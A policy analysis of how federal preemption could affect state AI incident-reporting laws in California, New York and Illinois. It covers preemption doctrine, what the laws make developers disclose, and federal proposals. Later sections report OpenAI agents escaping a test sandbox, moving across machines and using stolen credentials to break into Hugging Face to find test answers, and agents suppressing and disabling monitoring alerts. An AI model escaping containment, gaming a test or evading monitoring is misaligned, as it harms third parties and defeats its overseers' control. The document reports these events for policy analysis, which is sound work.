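# How federal preemption of state AI laws could affect incident transparency

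## What preemption is and how disclosure can be measured

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In the United States, both levels of government can regulate the same company, but federal law prevails where their rules conflict. States were the first to legislate on artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Congress and the White House have considered overriding such laws, with or without a federal rule to replace them. The outcome will affect incident transparency, which is how much regulators, affected people and the public learn about harmful or dangerous AI events.

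### How federal law displaces a state rule

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, describe how courts apply it. To illustrate their categories of preemption, suppose a state requires every AI developer to notify the state attorney general within three days when one of its models seriously injures someone, and to post a summary of the event online.

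Under express preemption, Congress states in a statute that federal law overrides state law. For example, the statute could bar states from imposing AI reporting requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. That wording alone would invalidate the hypothetical state rule.

Field preemption can apply even if the federal law has no sentence expressly overriding state law. If Congress created a thorough enough federal system of AI licensing, inspection and reporting, courts would infer that it had left the states no room to regulate. A state rule would then be invalid even if it copied the federal one word for word. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in 2012 about Arizona's rules on the registration of foreigners.

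Conflict preemption is narrower. Suppose a federal statute forbids developers to publish incident details until a federal inquiry ends. A developer cannot obey that statute and also post a summary required by state law, so the posting duty is preempted, while the three-day notice requirement to the attorney general can remain in force. Courts also find a conflict where a company could obey both laws but the state's rule obstructs a federal purpose, for instance if Congress had promised confidentiality to encourage developers to report candidly.

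The effect of an express preemption clause depends almost entirely on its wording. Adkins and colleagues describe a case in which a clause barring state requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones defeated California's slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have complied with both sets. Yet under two other statutes with similar wording, the Supreme Court let states keep rules that mirrored the federal ones and add a right to damages. A ban on state "requirements" normally covers the duties that judges enforce in injury suits, but a boat safety statute's ban on "a law or regulation" did not. Newer phrases lack such case law. The White House framework of March 2026 asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* points out that this term has no established meaning in preemption law.

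A president cannot preempt state AI laws alone. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes in its survey of American state law that laws of this kind generally stand until Congress acts. An executive order of December 2025 did not change that.

### Ceilings, floors and what lies between

A ceiling is a federal limit on how strict state rules can be. If Congress set a ceiling of fifteen days for incident reports, the hypothetical three-day deadline would be void. A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed, so under a fifteen-day floor the three-day deadline would stand and a thirty-day one would not. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption*, most environmental statutes use floors. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, California and Connecticut have set stricter air standards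 than the federal ones, and federal standards override laxer ones.

A savings clause is a passage in a federal statute that says which state laws or lawsuits survive it, but it does not guarantee that they will. Adkins and colleagues report that in a 2000 case on car safety, the Supreme Court relied on a savings clause to hold that the statute's express words did not preempt injury suits, but then held that the federal scheme preempted those same suits by implication.

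A moratorium is a ban on state laws for a set period, with or without a federal rule in their place.

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study of past technologies, describes two other options for Congress. One is a federal rule that states can enforce but not change. Congress wrote a tough rule of this kind for nutrition labels after states began drafting their own bills in the late 1980s and food makers asked for a single rule. If the invented rule followed this design, the attorney general could still sue a developer for missing the federal deadline, but not for missing a state one. The other option is a waiver for one state. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but allowed California, which had regulated first, to seek an exemption. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that industry found it could tolerate two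 standards but not more.

Congress can also attach a sunset date, after which states can regulate again. The Great American AI Act, a House bill described by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), would preempt state regulation of AI model development for three years after enactment. Alternatively, one government can accept a report filed with another. The developer files a single report with the federal government, and the state counts it as meeting the state's own reporting requirement. This reduces paperwork without reducing disclosure, provided the federal report contains the same facts and the same people can read it. If the federal government keeps that report confidential, the public loses the online summary.

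### Why the choice between a floor and a ceiling matters

Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argued that floors and ceilings differ in kind, not just in whether they guard against too little or too much regulation. A floor leaves other regulators at work. A ceiling, which Buzbee prefers to call a "unitary federal choice", gives the whole decision to one institution at one time, and nobody else has the power to correct that institution's errors. Buzbee thinks errors are likely enough to worry about because agencies and legislatures are slow, their information becomes outdated, and the industries they oversee can capture them. The ceilings Buzbee describes also block lawsuits, which removes a separate way of getting information from companies.

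The argument is especially strong for incident reporting, because a regulator would learn from the reports that its rule was wrong. Suppose Congress passed a rule that covered only events causing death, and near misses turned out to be the most informative failures. If the rule were a floor, a state could start collecting reports of near misses and show what the federal definition left out. A ceiling would prevent that, and the evidence for changing the rule might never reach anyone able to change it.

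Buzbee also reports the free-market answer, that preemption is meant to close off other regulators so that a company can plan around one rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a common economic theory that assigns each subject to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. Under this theory, state rules suit markets that differ from place to place, while national rules suit markets with large economies of scale, where a state can impose costs on the whole country without having to consider them. Training a large AI model looks much more like the second case because it takes heavy spending up front and yields a fairly uniform product sold everywhere. Untereiner (2007), a lawyer testifying to the Senate for the US Chamber of Commerce, called preemption "critically important" to business and to the national economy.

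The cost argument for uniform rules is weaker for reporting duties than for rules about how a company builds its product, because filing two forms about one event costs far less than building two versions of a model. But uniformity can also improve transparency, a benefit its opponents tend to overlook. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that regulators and databases define, classify and report AI incidents so differently that analysts struggle to compare them. A single federal definition would help, and a federal floor could supply it as well as a ceiling could, so long as states that asked for more kept the common core.

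### What Congress has usually done

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress preempted state laws on new technologies, it mainly wanted to keep conflicting state laws from fragmenting a national industry, to stop an outlier state from setting policy for everyone, or to draw on federal expertise, as with nuclear power. Preemption rarely covered a whole policy area. Major preemption laws were typically bipartisan, and passed when supporters of regulation could bargain with an industry that feared a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one.

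The study finds that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement, though this is a historical judgment based on well-known cases, not a count of statutes. Airlines are a partial exception, because in 1978 Congress pared back federal regulation of the industry and also barred states from regulating rates, routes or services. A federal replacement also need not match the state law it displaces. For example, Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food gave way to what the study calls a far weaker federal standard.

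They judged in September 2025 that state AI laws had not become a chaos of conflicting rules, and that transparency and incident reporting for model developers were natural places for federal law to begin. California and New York had not yet enacted their reporting laws at that point.

### The limit set by *Murphy v. NCAA*

The argument over whether Congress can forbid states to regulate AI without replacing their laws centers on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018). A federal statute had barred most states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey partly repealed its own ban, and the sports leagues sued. The Court struck down the federal provision because Congress cannot order state legislatures to pass laws or to refrain from passing them. To count as preemption, a provision must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress, and it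 must be "best read as one that regulates private actors". The betting provision failed the second requirement because it neither imposed duties on private actors nor gave them rights.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcement of state AI laws, which the Senate later rejected. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argued that the moratorium failed the *Murphy* test because its text did not purport to regulate private conduct and no federal AI framework accompanied it. Fu and Phillips-Robins also read *Murphy* as requiring an associated federal scheme. Riggs disagrees in *Moratoria After Murphy*. Under the *Murphy* opinion, a federal law may preempt by conferring rights as well as by imposing restrictions, and the Court read the 1978 airline statute as giving airlines a federal right even though it is phrased as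 a command to the states. In Riggs's view, a moratorium likewise gives companies a right not to be subject to state AI laws passed after a certain date. Riggs still thinks such a law would be a bad idea.

Riggs's reading seems to fit the text better. The betting statute stopped states from lifting restrictions, so it freed nobody from a legal duty, whereas an AI moratorium would free developers from duties under state law. Still, the airline statute was part of a larger federal scheme, and a court could treat that as essential.

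The dispute matters less for transparency than its prominence suggests. Even on the stricter reading of *Murphy*, Congress must regulate private conduct in some way but need not require incident reports. A federal statute could satisfy the Court by regulating some other aspect of AI development and still end every state reporting duty.

### Six questions and three routes

Breaking a disclosure duty into six questions makes it easier to judge whether a law raises or lowers disclosure. The table uses these questions to compare the invented state rule with an invented federal replacement.

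| Disclosure question | State rule | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Every AI developer | Only the largest developers |
| What triggers a report? | A serious injury | A death |
| How soon? | Three days | Thirty days |
| In what detail? | The model, the event and the safeguards that failed | The date and type of harm |
| Who may see it? | The attorney general and, in summary, the public | One federal agency, in confidence |
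| Who can enforce the duty? | The attorney general | The same federal agency |

Both columns describe "mandatory incident reporting", and a press release could use that phrase for either.

Existing laws do well on some measures of disclosure and poorly on others, and a single transparency score would hide those differences. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act sets short deadlines for reporting: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious incidents. But the Act's definition of an incident mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. The authorities that receive the reports also have no mandate to pool them or share them with the public, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

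The fifth question, who may see a report, needs care because incidents become known in three ways. A company can report to a regulator, which may keep the information confidential. Information can reach the public directly, through a company's own notice or an agency's database. Or an injured person can sue, and the court can order the company to hand over internal records, some of which become public in filings or at trial. Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor, describes injury law as a complement to direct regulation. Lawsuits are a slow source of information and depend on someone being hurt and finding a lawyer, but they can uncover documents that reporting forms don't cover.

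Preemption can close one route to disclosure and leave the others open. For example, a clause that covers only state reporting statutes does not affect injury suits. If a clause bars all state "requirements", it may end failure-to-warn claims, which allege that a maker should have warned of a danger, even as a new federal reporting duty takes effect.

### Why a count of reports misleads

Comparing the number of incident reports before and after a law changes can be misleading. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count combines how widely people use a system, how often each use does harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 serious injuries in one year and companies report 60 percent of them, which makes 600 reports. The next year injuries rise by half to 1,500, but a narrower law cuts the reported share to 30 percent, so the number of reports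 falls by a quarter to 450.

Incident totals also depend on what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, for cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Those entries represented an estimated two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because a few of the 2025 entries described large groups of users. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

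Each source is also biased in its own way. News-based databases miss incidents that nobody reported and over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched 1,901 AI incidents to corporate disclosures. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, warns that harms that build up slowly, such as dependency on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone could report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that court filing rates reflect the legal market's response to AI as much as the underlying harm.

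Researchers can correct for some of this. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incident counts by estimates of use, adjusts for the lag between an event and its report, and uses search trends to separate real changes in risk from bursts of public attention. These corrections cannot recover events that were never recorded. If a federal law ended a state's reporting duty without replacing it, the state's count would drop to zero the next year, regardless of how many incidents occurred.

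## What the California, New York and Illinois laws make AI developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law to make developers of the most powerful AI models report serious incidents to the government. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. The governor signed an amended version that closely follows California's law on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois used most of the same wording in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois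 laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so all practical experience so far comes from California.

### What developers publish and what they report

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two thresholds.

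Large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their models and respond to incidents. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. Smaller developers' reports need to cover little beyond the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law does not set a safety standard. A California State Assembly committee noted in a September 2025 analysis that the bill simply has developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

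Incident reports work differently, because they go to state agencies and stay there. This table answers the six disclosure questions for those reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who must report? | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Frontier developers |
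| What triggers a report? | A critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition |
| How soon? | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| How soon if lives are in imminent danger? | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| In what detail? | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, whether internal use was involved | Same | Same |
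| Who may see it? | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; other government bodies at its or the attorney general's discretion | An office in the Department of Financial Services; other government bodies at its discretion | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general; other government bodies at their discretion |
| Who can enforce the duty? | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
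| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. A company with a very large model and $400 million in revenue must report incidents, but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

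### The four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois copied the list. Three of the four kinds apply only if someone has been harmed.

One reporting category concerns model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A developer must report unauthorized access to the weights, or their theft or alteration, only if death or bodily injury results. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it to California. The act's own whistleblower chapter has a version of this category that also counts property damage, so its omission here looks either deliberate or careless.

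Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Because the statute refers only to "harm", a prosecutor might argue that a smaller loss from the same kind of risk qualifies, but the more natural reading is that the harm must reach one of those thresholds. The public would learn of an event that large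 without a reporting law, although a report might help explain its cause.

A loss of control over a frontier model is also reportable if it causes even one death or bodily injury. Property damage does not count, which excludes most cyberattacks.

The remaining category is the only one that requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the closest the law comes to collecting reports of near misses, and it leaves a lot to the developer's judgment, because the developer is the first to decide whether the behavior was deceptive and whether the added risk was material.

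Most harms that arise in ordinary use are not on the list. The self-harm cases involving chatbots that Mengesha and colleagues counted would be reportable only if a court ruled that the conversations were a loss of control.

### Deadlines, summaries and secrecy

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the 72-hour window in New York and Illinois is considerably shorter than California's 15 days. When the period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. A developer that investigates slowly can argue in California that it has not yet discovered an incident, whereas in the other two states the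 period starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

Cal OES's incident report form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was being used internally. The statute does not require the developer to name the safeguard that failed or say what it has changed since. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. New York's office could address some of these omissions on its own, because the RAISE Act lets it consider further reporting requirements, including information from after an incident.

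Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries cover a period that transparency reports miss, since a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

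California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from its Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. The legislature explained in the act that such reports may contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched vulnerability, but a weaker one for never disclosing that an incident took place, which the exemption allows because it has no expiry date.

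Each year, Cal OES sends the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and this summary is what the public sees. So few companies are above the computing threshold that Cal OES may have trouble writing anything specific without identifying one of them. In New York and Illinois, the annual report must also recommend any changes the law needs. California's Department of Technology conducts a separate yearly review, but it covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers, so the department can make recommendations about who must report but not about what triggers a report.

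### When a federal report can take the place of a state one

SB 53 lets California accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares that it will follow the federal rule, meeting the federal requirements counts as complying with California's incident reporting section. Failing to meet them counts as a violation of California law, so the state attorney general can still sue. If the federal rule stops being equivalent, Cal OES must revoke the designation.

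This gives companies a single rule to follow, while California still decides whether that rule is good enough. It can also give a voluntary federal standard some legal force, because a developer that opts into designated guidance and then ignores it breaks state law. The clause does not change the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports.

A federal rule that developers follow in place of California's need not require them to send California any reports. Cal OES could therefore be unaware of incidents reported under that rule, and its annual summary, which covers only incidents it has reviewed, would omit them. New York addresses this by requiring developers who use the federal route to send its office a copy of each report when they file it. Illinois does not require copies, but it accepts only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

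SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true even if SB 53 did not say so. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. A defense contract with a secrecy term might therefore suspend the developer's duty to report without a vote in Congress.

### What the first year produced

There is no official count yet of the incidents developers have reported. Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and the public can report incidents confidentially, but gives no total. The first annual summary is due from January 1, 2027. A low count would not by itself show that few incidents had occurred.

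The best test of California's AI law so far is a July 2026 incident that the law probably didn't cover. AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's account, reported in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and used stolen credentials to get in.

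KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require a report, and this is clearly right for three of the four categories. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, which rules out the weights and loss-of-control categories, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The deception category is less clear. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, and escaping the sandbox was not part of the test.

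OpenAI would have a better argument that its agents had not deceived it. Exploiting a software flaw can defeat a control without misleading anyone, and the agents used the stolen credentials to fool Hugging Face, not OpenAI. The state could answer that agents that slip past their developer's barriers unnoticed fit the category, and that the act lists an unsupervised cyberattack as an example of catastrophic conduct. The text probably favors OpenAI, though not by as much as KQED suggests.

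Because of the public records exemption, outsiders have no right to learn whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. KQED reports that a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Those authorities may or may not include Cal OES.

The public learned of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on July 16, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. Neither a 15-day nor a 72-hour reporting deadline would have helped before then, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed.

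Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law is still strong and that its supporters had worked hard to write a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's first attempt the year before. The defense of the narrow triggers is therefore partly political, since Newsom might have vetoed a broader bill too. Wiener added that the work isn't finished, but New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. If an incident like the July break-in happened in 2027, it would raise the same doubt in all three states, with a shorter deadline in two of them.

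A later episode may fit the deception category better. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were acting against the developer's own monitoring, outside an evaluation. Whether the episode was reportable would depend on whether suppressing an alert counts as deception and whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

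### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older and more general laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still count as one. The remedies listed in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) include court orders, restitution, surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, but not SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million.

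The choice is a little surprising, because some of the allegations resemble things SB 53 prohibits. The complaint says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. SB 53 bars misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The reason may be that SB 53 ties these duties to risks of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, while a consumer protection law covers ordinary deception.

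The state's investigation has already brought out more than the reporting law did, at least in public. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of an inquiry into the break-in (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI then admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, or about a third at most. Most of the incidents may well have been minor, and few are likely to have met SB 53's definition. Still, SB 53 was meant to inform the government about dangerous behavior in AI models, and it did not clearly entitle the state to hear about any of them.

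Subpoenas have limits too. The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by responding largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

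States without a frontier AI law can also use general powers of this kind. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the break-in. A federal clause that preempted only state AI statutes would not affect these powers.

### Checking what developers disclose

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the law binds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify that they keep them. The group expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

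Events have partly supported the group's view. In February 2026 a watchdog organization claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). An outside group had to raise the issue. But a company's published commitments at least give outsiders something to check its conduct against, unlike incident reports that nobody outside government can read.

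The fullest defense comes from Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer. They argue that acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. It relies on companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it lets government bodies verify the claims. Two members of the writing group have since moved to Cal OES and to Anthropic, a large AI developer, so the report is well informed but not entirely detached.

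The argument is persuasive for frameworks, since nobody yet knows which safety practices work best, but less so for incidents. If the law is meant to gather evidence, it is hard to see why it should leave out near misses, which provide evidence without anyone being hurt. Ziosi and colleagues concede part of this. They write that California will need to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents, and they treat how to sort incident information as a design question the state still has to answer.

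Illinois went further on verification by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls this a first for a state AI law. In the engrossed bill, though, the audit covers the section on frameworks and transparency reports, while the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor would examine whether a developer followed its published procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, but the bill does not explicitly require the auditor to look for incidents the developer failed to report.

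Employees are therefore the most likely source of news about an unreported incident. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who report certain concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. The term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem while doing other work does not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting a legal violation. Illinois's bill has similar protections for covered employees and also protects any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the act. New York's final law has no whistleblower provisions of its own, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute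 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out.

The narrow definition of an incident also weakens these protections. If an event is not reportable, a company breaks no reporting rule by staying silent, and an employee who speaks up cannot cite a violation of one. SB 53 then protects a covered employee only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Someone at OpenAI who wanted to tell the attorney general about the Hugging Face break-in before it became public would have had to decide alone whether the situation met that standard.

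## What the federal proposals would do to state incident reporting

The first federal proposals to override state AI laws, in 2025, would have prevented states from requiring incident reports without creating a federal reporting requirement. Two later House proposals would have replaced state reporting requirements with federal ones that were stricter in several respects. By December 2026, the leading bills in Congress left stricter state laws in place. None of these proposals has become law.

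### Overrides with no federal reporting duty

The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. It applied to state rules "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as Bullock recounts in *AI Federalism* (2025), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI. In the Senate, supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted "generally applicable" laws and tied it to new federal money for broadband. The Senate still voted 99–1 in July 2025 to take it out of the budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

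California's reporting law was still a bill at the time, so the moratorium would have blocked state incident reporting before it began. The result would have been weaker on all six disclosure questions than the laws the states later passed. Bullock objected more to the moratorium's breadth than to deregulation. The 1978 airline statute was also deregulatory, but it let states keep their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing.

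In November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried again to preempt state AI laws, through the annual defense bill, but the second attempt also failed. California congresswoman Matsui objected in a letter noting that 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers had opposed the earlier version (Matsui, 2025).

President Donald Trump then turned to executive power, issuing an order in December 2025 that directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Justice Department formed the task force in January 2026. The disclosure standard could have become the first federal incident-reporting rule for AI, although it is doubtful that Congress gave the commission the power to issue one.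 Neither measure has displaced a state reporting duty so far. California's law took effect three weeks after the order and remains in force, and New York and Illinois have since finished theirs.

The four-page White House framework of March 20, 2026 calls for preempting state laws that impose "undue burdens". Just Security listed state reporting requirements for frontier developers among the framework's main targets, and found that child safety was the only area in which the framework would place obligations on AI developers. If Congress followed the framework, those reporting requirements would disappear without a federal equivalent.

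### "Undue burden" and "generally applicable"

The term "undue burden" comes from the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits state laws even where Congress has not acted. Under the doctrine's main test, a court weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Just Security points out that the White House version instead considers the burden on AI development and use, and does not weigh it against any benefits. A state could argue that incident reporting is not an undue burden because filling in a form costs a large developer very little, but the court would have no clear way to take into account what the state learns from the reports.

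The framework would spare "generally applicable" state laws, as the later version of the moratorium would have done. Just Security found no precedent for this phrase in preemption statutes either. It is unclear, for example, how the phrase would apply to a state rule that makes employers audit their hiring software for racial bias. The underlying ban on discrimination applies to every employer, but the audit rule applies only to automated tools, and the framework does not specify which of the two a court should consider when deciding whether the rule is generally applicable.

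Incident reporting is a simpler case because SB 53 singles out AI developers, so it is not generally applicable on any sensible reading. The consumer protection and nuisance laws behind California's suit against OpenAI are generally applicable, so that suit could probably go ahead. Just Security doubts that general laws will be enough, because AI companies argue in court that those laws don't fit them. In cases over chatbots and suicide, developers have argued that product liability law doesn't apply because a chatbot is a service. They also deny owing a duty of care to users who turn to a chatbot for therapy.

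### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Under the draft, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" (quoted in MLex, *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws*, 2026). The ban would last three years.

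Unlike the moratorium, the draft includes a federal reporting duty. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison with the state laws, developers would report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department. They would have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk, the same deadlines as in California. The draft's definition of an incident is broader than California's because it does not require that anyone be harmed, but narrower because it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The draft also exempts developers with $50 million or less in revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell could train an extremely capable model without having to report incidents.

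Trahan's office preferred not to call this preemption. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" some state laws, including SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, and "preempt" others. The bill doesn't make this distinction, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out. In either case, the state could no longer enforce its own statute.

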